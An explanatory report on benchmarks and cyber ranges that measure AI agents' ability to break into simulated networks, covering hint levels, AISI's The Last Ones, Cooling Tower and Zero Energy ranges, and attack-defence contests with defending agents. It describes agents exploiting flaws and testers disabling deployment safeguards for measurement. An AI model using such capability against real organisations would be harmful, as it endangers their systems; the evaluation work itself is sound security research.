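All four models lost about ten points, but GPT-5.6-Luna lost a third of its successes and Kimi-K3 only about a sixth. Which model did best therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of earlier successes. The models ranked in the same order at every network size, whereas the CAGE defenders changed order after the machines were swapped. This is mild evidence that scores on a small network can predict the ranking on a larger one, though four models are too few to confirm this.

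Adding machines also raised the median number of tool calls by between 51% and 74%. In the largest networks, the median run lasted about an hour, the nominal time limit, for every model except GPT-5.6-Luna, so some of those models' failures may be attacks that ran out of time. But GPT-5.6-Luna lost almost as many points with a median run of 35 minutes, so the time limit is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

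The extra machines are distractions that an agent can ignore and still succeed, so the comparison tests the ability to search a crowded network more than the ability to use that network's peculiarities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges cover only simple chains of documented flaws.

OpenRange, an open-source project now managed by a group named Vecna, can generate variants for training as well as testing. According to an article on Starlog, it does this because agents trained on a fixed range end up "learning the map rather than the strategy". The user describes an organisation's departments, security and typical behaviour, and the software produces several networks that fit the description but differ in detail.

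According to OpenRange's *Builder + Validator Design*, a language model drafts a specification and ordinary software turns it into a working network. Ten checks follow, eight mechanical and two based on a language model's advice. Vecna's *OpenRange* states that every task is guaranteed to be solvable before an attempt starts, but notes that some of the documentation describes plans rather than the project's current state. Such checks are needed because, as *AgentCyTE* (2025) notes, language models are unreliable at writing runnable scenarios without constraints.

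It is harder to check whether the variants differ in ways that matter. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because a generated range can be structurally correct and still have little substance. A thousand networks from one generator may all follow the same few patterns. An agent that trains on most of them could do well on the rest by learning those patterns, but fail on a network that a real company built over twenty years.

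## Separating discovery from exploitation

When an agent fails a hacking task, testers can use hints to help work out whether it missed the weakness or found it but couldn't exploit it. They run the task with and without information the agent would otherwise have to find, such as which page of a website has a flaw. If the agent succeeds only with the hint, discovery was probably the obstacle. If it fails either way, the missing information was not the only problem.

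Suppose an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks unaided and 50 with hints, so the hints turned 30 of its 80 failures into successes. Those 30 may not include every failure of discovery, because the agent may also have missed flaws that it couldn't have exploited anyway. Some of the 30 may not be failures of discovery at all, because a hint also saves effort that the agent can spend on the attack, and a detailed hint can give part of the attack away.

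Discovery is also broader than adaptation, since it includes spotting flaws in common products. A hint condition provides evidence about environment-specific adaptation only if the hint is about the environment's idiosyncrasies, and most published hints are about flaws.

### Earlier tests with graded information

Trainers already used hints in security exercises for people. *Visual Feedback for Players of Multi-Level Capture the Flag Games* (2019) describes a game in which trainees could give up points for a hint, or see the full solution to a level and score nothing for it. Similarly, AI agents attempting Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks worked either unaided or through smaller questions that guided them, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the unaided agents, at 17.5%, while o1-preview scored highest among those with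 guidance.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the public description of each flaw. The agents generally did better with the description, but AutoGPT did better without it over five attempts. Its logs showed that it had found easier flaws than those described. The benchmark gave credit for any of eight kinds of damage, whichever flaw the agent used, so a description could lead an agent away from an easier flaw.

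The overall effect of the descriptions is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report best success rates of 13% without the descriptions and 25% with them, but *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 10.0% and 12.5%. It also notes that later auditors found problems with the original evaluation design.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. It used four levels of information: none, the category of weakness, the title of the original report, and the full report. The agents scored between 0% and 12.5% with no information and between 32.5% and 67.5% with the full report. The agent that did best unaided came fourth with the report, and one that found nothing unaided exploited 55% of the flaws with it. This is only weak evidence that finding and exploiting flaws are separate abilities, because the top unaided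 score of 12.5% represents just five flaws and the unaided ranking could easily have come out differently.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 documented flaws in open-source software. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the source code. The higher levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of the crash it causes, and finally the patch and the repaired code. An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9.4% with the description. The crash record and the patch raised its success much further, but they help with more than discovery. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) avoids the top two levels because they leak parts of the solution.

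Hints also had a large effect in EVMbench, a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Telling agents a flaw's location raised their attack success rate from 63% to 96%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The developers concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, found the opposite on 22 real incidents that took place after the models' release. Five agents attempted all 22 without hints and completed none of the attacks, although the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65% of the flaws. Besides knowing the flaw, an agent had to read the state of a copied blockchain, prepare the necessary funds, fit the attack to the circumstances and finish with a profit. Some adaptation may therefore come after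 discovery, and a hint about the flaw would not reveal that adaptation.

### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) extended CyberGym's graded levels to simulated company networks. The benchmark has two parts. The web part contains 110 flaws in 15 real applications. Of these, 56 were public and 18 unpublished. The designers added the other 36, placing them deep enough that agents would have to explore.

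The network part has eight cyber ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of which play no role in the intended attack. The researchers call these tasks "post-exploitation", a term for what an intruder does after gaining access, but the agents start outside and have to break into the first machine themselves.

The researchers tested six systems, each consisting of a model and a scaffold. Where a model's developer offered its own scaffold, they used that one, such as Codex for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All the systems had the same prompts and tools, with up to 150 steps for each web application, 500 for each network and a limit of two hours. Each system made three attempts at every hint level:

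| Hint level | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The application's address | The addresses of the entry points |
| Partial | Also the pages that contain flaws | Also the subnetworks and the machines that connect them |
| Full | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific known flaws or other weaknesses, such as misconfigurations and the locations of leaked passwords |

With full hints, GPT-5.5's success rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks. These figures, like those for the other systems, are averages over the three attempts:

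| Model | Web, no hints | Web, partial | Web, full | Networks, no hints | Networks, partial | Networks, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
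| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 gained 16 points from learning which pages had flaws and only about one more from learning the type of flaw. The other systems gained six to nine points from the locations, while the flaw types had mixed effects. This suggests that finding the right page was a major obstacle. GPT-5.5's unaided results support this, since it found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

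Even with full hints, GPT-5.5 missed two-thirds of the web flaws and failed at more than half of the network goals, so discovery was far from the only obstacle. The hints reduced its failures by only about a fifth in both parts. An agent that knows the page and the type of flaw still has to work out which input is vulnerable and build a working attack.

Chance also affected the results. GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws in at least one of its three unaided attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one. On the networks, the published percentages are consistent with 41 scored goals, so GPT-5.5's 14.6-point gain would be about six goals per attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are even less certain because the model refused to continue in 12 network attempts, which the researchers excluded.

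### Hints about flaws and hints about the environment

The network map is the hint that most clearly concerns an idiosyncrasy, since each range has its own layout. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, and three of the other systems did slightly worse with it. The agents may already have been able to work out the layout, or they may have been unable to use the map, and the scores fit either explanation. The map may also have become useful once the agents knew what to attack, but this can't be tested because no system received the list of weaknesses without the map.

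Most of the improvement on the networks came with that list, which mixed two kinds of information. The catalogue number of a known flaw lets an agent draw on general knowledge about that flaw, whereas the location of a leaked password is specific to one network. So the increase from 31.7% to 46.3% doesn't measure adaptation.

The web hints are similarly mixed. A published flaw in a standard application exists in every unpatched copy of that version, but the 36 flaws the designers added exist only in the benchmark's copies. If hints raised scores more on the added flaws than on the published ones, that would be better evidence of a problem with adaptation, but the reported scores combine all 110 flaws.

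In one network attack, agents took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the passwords and internal information that would have led them further into the network. None of the six systems completed the attack unaided, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing. This result is more revealing than the averages because it shows a failure to adapt. The agents could exploit a known product but missed information specific to that organisation.

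The rankings give less support to the idea that discovery is a separate ability. On the networks, the six systems ranked in the same order with full hints as with none. On the web tasks, the main change was that DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly overtook Qwen-3.7-Max. If discovery were largely independent of exploitation, the hints should have changed the order more. But there were only six systems, and GPT-5.5 was so far ahead on the networks that hints were unlikely to move it from first place.

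### Valid flaws outside the list

AgentCyberRange's web grader first checks that an attack had a real effect, then compares its location with the benchmark's list of flaws. A valid flaw that isn't on the list gets no credit. The agents found several such flaws. Some were already public and others were new, including one that GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image-generation workflows.

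The unaided scores therefore understate what the agents found and may exaggerate the benefit of hints. An unaided agent that finds an unlisted flaw gets no credit, while a hint directs the same agent to a flaw that counts. Part of GPT-5.5's 17-point gain on the web tasks could have come from this redirection. Liu, Dai and colleagues don't give a count of the unlisted flaws, so it's hard to know how large the effect was. The problem is smaller on the networks, where the grader looks for a file that the agent leaves on each machine it controls, however it got in.

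Other benchmarks have had the same problem. Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's input crashed a program even after developers had patched the flaw the input was meant to reproduce. They traced these crashes to nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete patches. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) acknowledges that the benchmark's graders cannot reliably tell whether an extra finding is a flaw that human auditors missed or a false alarm. The lists of known flaws can also contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, reported that at least four of EVMbench's high-severity flaws were not exploitable in practice.

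Testers could accept any successful attack, as CVE-Bench does, but then they may not know which flaw the agent used or whether a hint about it mattered. Manual review of unlisted findings would solve this, but it would take experts' time. It would be especially worthwhile in a test of adaptation, because an agent that notices a flaw the designers overlooked may be adapting very well.

### Newer models

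Stronger models have appeared since June 2026, but the AgentCyberRange project page still shows only the original results. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and patch flaws, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 80.4% in November, GPT-6 Sol 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 77.9%. These scores combine finding flaws with patching them, so they don't show how much discovery alone has improved.

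The evidence of progress is clearer for exploitation. *ExploitGym* gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, so the agent doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the original 898 challenges (about 17%), and GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (about 13%). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on a slightly smaller version of the test.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which showed a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but left the practical gain in finding them unclear. If exploitation has improved faster than discovery, hints may well help today's models more than they helped GPT-5.5.

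## Simulated company networks, with and without a planted route

An agent can only discover what a network contains, and designers choose nearly everything in a cyber range. The design therefore limits how much adaptation the range can test. The most important design choice is whether to include a planted route, which is a deliberately built path to the goal. AISI has tested models on ranges with and without one.

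### How designers build a range

Designers start by inventing an organisation, whose business determines what an attacker would want, which machines the staff need and who should have access to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research section.

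Ghanem said AISI wanted ranges with several operating systems, including Windows, and with firewalls separating groups of machines. The software that runs ordinary hacking puzzles handles these features poorly, so AISI runs virtual machines (complete simulated computers) on powerful physical servers. This lets its designers arrange the network as they like and safely install ordinary software that lacks security updates.

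The network also has to contain something for the agent to discover. Ghanem's example was a document on one machine that leaks information about the architecture of another part of the network. The agent can't know the document's contents in advance, so an agent that reads it and changes its plan has adapted to that particular company.

Ghanem thought that automatic range generators were bad at this. They typically combine a stock of weaknesses in different ways, which produces plenty of routes. But scattering related clues across a network so that they form one coherent story is very hard unless somebody designs the network as a whole. RangeFactory's generator produced more than a thousand networks, far more than anyone could build by hand, but an agent may have more to learn from a hand-built range.

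Designers also choose the defences, which can include protective settings, software that raises alerts, and people who respond to the alerts. They decide whether the agent starts outside the network or with a foothold in it. They also decide what counts as success, which can mean more than finding a hidden string. Ghanem suggested checking whether the agent got data out of the network or affected a simulated industrial controller.

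Ready-made ranges rarely suit these purposes. According to Ghanem, some were designed around the AI of the early 2020s, mostly agents that learned by trial and error. Many others were built to train people, and they tend to restrict the player's options to demonstrate a single weakness. An attack on a real company is much more open-ended, and an intruder can combine several weaknesses and still get nowhere. The people who could build better ranges are mostly busy defending real networks.

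### What a planted route measures

A planted route makes partial progress easy to score. The designers know the steps in advance, so they can number them and count how many an agent completes. If two agents fail, testers can still see which got further and where each stopped. The designers can also estimate how long each step would take a person. And they know that the goal is reachable, so if every agent fails, they can rule out an unreachable goal as the cause.

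Without a planted route, testers lose most of these advantages. They can record whether an agent reached the goal, how long it took and what it cost, but they have no obvious way to score a failed attempt. Experts could read the logs and judge how close the agent came, but they would have no agreed list of the discoveries that matter.

A planted route makes scoring easy, but the test then measures whether an agent can find what somebody left for it. Designers plant weaknesses they already know about, with clues they expect a capable attacker to notice. Unlike a real attacker, an agent can also assume that there is a way through, which the PACEbench paper criticises as a "presumption of guilt".

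Step counts can also undervalue originality. Suppose an agent ignores the planted route, finds a promising weakness the designers overlooked, and runs out of tokens just before it reaches the goal. It could score lower than an agent that followed the planted route partway and got stuck. AgentCyberRange had a similar problem with valid flaws that weren't on its list.

A range with a planted route can still test adaptation if a step depends on a fact that exists only in that network, since an agent must learn the fact to complete the step as the designer planned. But the designer has to think of the idiosyncrasies along the route, whereas those in real networks accumulate over years through decisions made without intruders in mind.

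### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range with a planted route is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated in a research paper that a human expert would need 14 hours, and in a later post that they would need 20, so neither estimate is very precise.

The paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* added Mythos Preview in April 2026. The averages rose with newer models and with larger token budgets:

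| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Progress was log-linear in the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of the improvement levelling off. For Opus 4.6, this increase added about six steps. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to reach 22 steps, which Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. AISI paid roughly $85 for 100 million tokens, so a billion-token run would cost about $850, and it would require no extra skill from the person running the agent.

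A larger budget lets an agent explore more of the network and make more attempts at the same obstacle, and we can't tell from an average step count which of the two made the difference. The results at the larger budget are also less certain for some models, such as Opus 4.5, which had 15 runs at 10 million tokens but only five at 100 million.

The steps vary in difficulty too. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours (43%). An agent can therefore complete two-thirds of the steps and still have more than half of the work left.

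In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged only about 18.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a snapshot of the model at one point in its training) had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that ability can jump without a new product release, so a result applies to one version of a model and may be out of date for the next.

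However, ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The improvement is still probably real, because the newer version also completed AISI's industrial range, which the earlier one had failed to complete.

GPT-5.5 also has two published results on The Last Ones. gentic.news reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reported 3 of 10. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's higher score to the newer checkpoint but doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.5's, which could come from a new set of attempts or a corrected count. The difference is too small to matter much, since a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would succeed exactly twice in 28% of ten-attempt tests and exactly three times in 25%.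 For the same reason, these figures can't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the April version of Mythos Preview.

AISI expected scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which benefit more from large budgets. The gap in scores between an old model and a new one may therefore depend on the token budget testers set.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a form of operational technology (computers that monitor and control physical equipment). In early 2026, the most recent models completed between 1.2 and 1.4 steps on average and never more than three, but they were the first to complete any steps reliably.

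Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, getting stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned against concluding from this result that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

A range's name usually describes its setting or final goal, but its score depends on whatever stops the agents. A range filled with local peculiarities to test adaptation could therefore measure general skill instead. This would happen if a difficult but standard obstacle came early, because most agents would fail there and never reach the peculiar part.

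Success on a whole range is easier to interpret than failure. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, so it must have been able to handle both the IT and the industrial steps. But its industrial skills hadn't necessarily improved, since the earlier version may already have had them and lacked only what it needed to get through the IT sections.

The April results also contain a small hint about adaptation. The same version of Mythos Preview could sometimes take over one simulated company's entire network, yet it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of another, Cooling Tower. Something particular to Cooling Tower may have caused the trouble, or its IT steps may have been harder, since AISI didn't design the two networks to be equally difficult. Separating these explanations would require two networks of matched difficulty.

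### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the most capable models. It then built several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it.

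AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find and use a way through a well-designed company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The designers worked out how an attacker might get in and tried to prevent it (threat modelling), and the NCSC helped review the design. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

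An unplanted route is a weakness that the designers missed or didn't know how to remove. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths that the institute had not intentionally placed, which rules out the objection that the models merely followed a planted route.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
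|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

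Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months of construction. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. But the range showed a ceiling effect the first time AISI used it, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The models still differed in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing little more than a third of its predecessor's time and about 40% of the money.

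GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are hard to interpret. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A count of steps would have given some idea of how close it came. Without one, the three models scored either nothing or full marks, whereas scores on The Last Ones rose gradually from 1.7 steps to 22.

### Original research and adaptation

The agents received only the objective. Zorz reports that to attack the hardened services, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they had learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

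Some of this closely resembles adaptation. An agent that forms a hypothesis about a network and then tests it is trying to infer something it couldn't have known in advance. The agent in the payroll example also had to combine facts from several systems. The agents had no internet access, so anything they used came from their training or from the network itself.

However, the work also drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems and the analysis of protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate. Companies everywhere use the same protocols and operating systems, so a new weakness in one of them, like the browser flaws in OpenAI's trial, isn't specific to one organisation.

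Both kinds of work probably played a part, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between them. To demonstrate adaptation in the strict sense, AISI would have to show that the successful attacks depended on something specific to Zero Energy. The evidence for stronger general problem-solving is clearer, and AISI drew that conclusion.

The new behaviour may be partly due to the new range. An agent has little reason to do original research when known techniques are enough, and the small, weakly defended network in The Last Ones probably gave agents less reason to do it than Zero Energy did. Earlier models may have had some of this ability without needing to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range doesn't fully explain the difference, but one older model is weak evidence.

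The result also bears on OpenAI's decision to rate its Astra models Critical. OpenAI had published relatively little evidence about attacks on whole organisations to support that rating, and Thesis9 reports that AISI believes Zero Energy provides some. The part of OpenAI's definition that covers such attacks doesn't require a real target, so a simulated company can qualify, but it's still unclear how hardened this one was.

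### Advantages the models had

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies when it deploys the models, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary customer could do. Switching off the safeguards was sensible for measuring ability, because refusals would have made failures hard to interpret, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 in AgentCyberRange.

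Automated protection ran on the machines during the attacks, but no security team, human or AI, investigated suspicious activity or shut the agents out. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, and an attentive team might well have noticed something in that time. The test can't show whether the model would have avoided detection, because it didn't need to.

A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible until they had broken into other machines. AISI treats this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the agents effectively started with a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower gave agents a foothold on purpose, so the error makes Zero Energy more like those earlier ranges and a weaker test of breaking in from outside.

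The error was arguably also one of the most realistic things about the range. Nobody had planned it, no manual could have described it, and real companies constantly make mistakes like it. If an agent had to notice the error before it could benefit, it was adapting to Zero Energy in the sense that matters here. But the error also makes it harder for AISI to say which barriers the models overcame. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

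Two of the technical caveats weaken the claim that the network was hardened. The designers had turned off a set of Windows protections because they worked badly with the range's layers of virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in mid-November. The missing updates make success there weaker evidence about the best-maintained networks, but the network is still realistic in this respect because many real organisations are at least that slow to update.

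The objective was also narrow. The agents had to gain administrative control of one section of the network, and the test ended there. Zero Energy did not measure whether they could steal data unnoticed, keep access for months or disrupt the company's work, all of which an intruder might want to do.

AISI nonetheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable for the models' abilities in this environment, but 12 out of 12 is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because a monitored, fully updated network could be considerably harder to attack.

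### The missing idiosyncrasies

Zero Energy was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines, and had no real users or old systems. AISI acknowledges that this is unusual. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, including outside providers that check who is logging in.

These gaps remove many of the peculiarities that an intruder would have to learn in a real company:

| Kind of idiosyncrasy | In Zero Energy |
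|---|---|
| Names and addresses | Present, but chosen by the designers |
| Layout | Present, but on a small scale and with no cloud services |
| Configuration and trust between machines | Present, but largely in line with good practice and without links to cloud providers |
| Custom software | No old in-house programs left over from earlier years |
| People's habits | Absent, because nobody worked there |
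| Physical processes | Outside the range's scope, which was an IT network |

The lack of old systems may be the most important gap for a test of adaptation. Many of a company's oddities, such as a forgotten server or a program that only one former employee understood, come from its history, but a network that experts designed and finished within five months has almost no history.

The range's good security probably also made it less idiosyncratic. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, which a model can learn from published guidance, so an agent could predict a good deal about how the network works before looking at it. Zero Energy was a much harder target than The Last Ones, but not necessarily a more idiosyncratic one. A neglected network might be far easier to break into, yet an intruder might need more local knowledge to find something in it.

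It is unclear whether the gaps made the task easier overall. A larger company has more users and forgotten machines through which an agent might get in, but it also has more to search through. Every model tested on RangeFactory's networks did worse when the designers added machines. Thesis9 makes the same point about Zero Energy, whose small size left fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

Zero Energy is also only one network. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 74% on this range. More runs would narrow that estimate, but they wouldn't show how much success varies between companies, because every run uses the same one. AISI left its earlier ranges out of its estimates of how fast models were improving, partly because it had only two. It also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than those ranges, and it hasn't yet published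 Zero Energy results for any other developer's models.

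## Networks that change and defend themselves

AISI's agents never faced anyone who could respond to them, even in Zero Energy. A real company might notice an intruder, change its passwords and disconnect a machine. Much of what the intruder had learned would then be wrong, and coping with that takes a different kind of adaptation.

### Places and opponents

An agent adapts to a place when it learns facts that stay true unless the agent itself changes them. It adapts to an opponent when it adjusts to someone who changes those facts in response to its actions. In the payroll example, if nobody is watching, the old server will keep connecting to the new one, and the agent can rely on that. But a defender who notices the agent reading logs might shut the old server down. The agent then has to realise that its information is out of date, and it will do better still if it can predict the defender's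 next move.

Researchers who study learning among several agents call this problem non-stationarity. When other agents adapt too, "the learning target moves", as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. They sort the ways of handling this into five levels of sophistication. The simplest is to ignore the changes, the next is to forget old information, and the most advanced is to reason about what the opponent is thinking.

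A static range can't distinguish these levels because its state changes only when the agent acts. An agent therefore loses nothing by never rechecking a fact, and wastes tokens if it keeps rechecking. Agents also faced no penalty for setting off alerts in the ranges before Zero Energy. AISI lists this as one reason those ranges were easier targets than real networks.

### Attack-and-defence contests in 2025

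Early tests of language models against opponents used a format from human hacking competitions. Two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's while protecting its own. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Teams patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases and broke into the opposing machine in 28.3%.

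However, fewer than half of the teams that patched something also kept their services fully available, so defenders met this stricter standard only 23.9% of the time. The rate fell to 15.2% when the researchers also required that no intruder had got in. Even that figure includes matches in which the attacker failed to find or exploit anything, so it doesn't measure defence alone.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, published the same month, combines similar contests with puzzles, cyber ranges, privacy tests and knowledge questions. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) reported that models scored 70% to 89% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios with an opponent.

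These percentages aren't comparable. The knowledge scores are shares of questions answered correctly, whereas the 20% to 40% range matches the share of contests that each model won. A model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines each. GPT-5 won four, lost two and tied four, while Claude Sonnet 4 won two, lost three and tied five. Only one team can win each contest, so the two teams' average win rate can't exceed 50%, however good the models are, and every tie lowers it.

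Scores had also fallen much of the way on tests without an opponent. alias1 scored 89% on one knowledge test, but only 31% on the Cybench puzzles and 50% on CAIBench's undefended ranges.

CAIBench was written entirely by employees of Alias Robotics, which developed alias1, the CAI scaffold and the contest machines. The paper reports that CAI with alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. But that result comes from only two machines, both rated very easy, and compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from a single match. On average, alias1 took 69.6% of the available points and the next best agents 42.6%, a clear but much smaller lead.

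### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026), by a group that included several of the same researchers, put defenders into whole networks. The researchers first ran an attacking agent on undefended networks, then repeated some of the attacks with defending agents active.

The tests used three tiers of infrastructure. The simplest consisted of two training labs from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The middle tier consisted of eight networks of 2 to 30 machines from MHBench, an open-source platform. The most realistic tier consisted of two networks from CYBER RANGES, which supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One represented a technology company, and the other linked a healthcare provider with a government agency.

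Claude Opus 4.6, running in CAI, was the attacker in every defended test. It received an entry point and a goal but no network map or passwords. Human operators sometimes told it to continue after a pause but gave no tactical advice.

The defending agents ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that organisations can run on their own equipment. They could make a machine's settings more secure, watch for intruders and respond to them. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the defender had a full map, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. On MHBench, where sessions lasted an hour, the researchers tried three arrangements: one agent guarding a single machine, a separate agent for every machine, and one central agent controlling all of them.

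| Tier | Network | Without defenders | With defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | Small lab, 2 machines | 5 of 5 flags | Not tested |
| Hack The Box | Large lab, 15 machines | 14 of 27 flags | Not tested |
| MHBench | All eight networks | 67 of 164 flags | Tested on two networks only |
| MHBench | 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with one machine guarded, 0 with all guarded |
| MHBench | 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine guarded, 0 with all guarded |
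| CYBER RANGES | Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 against Opus 4.6, 11 against alias2-mini |
| CYBER RANGES | Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines, including some outside the original 15 | 0 against either defender |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as 41% to 100% success without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. The 41% is an average across MHBench, and on one of its networks the attacker captured only 8 of 25 flags (32%).

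The range given for defended networks leaves out results from the weaker defences. With one machine guarded, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and on the company network alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of machines lost. The 55% seems to be the six machines Opus 4.6 lost as a share of the 11 lost without a defender. As a share of all 13 machines, it would be 46%.

Some comparisons are also uneven. The undefended attack on the healthcare and government network lasted about 48 hours over five sessions, while both defended attacks lasted less than seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only 3 of the 15 machines, which is a fairer figure to compare with the zero taken when the network was defended.

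With Opus 4.6 defending the company network, the attacker took over six machines, the same number as in its first undefended session, which crashes had interfered with. It still gained control of the company's central account system, so the run counted as a win for the attacker. But it needed about 12 hours, compared with 4 in the better undefended session.

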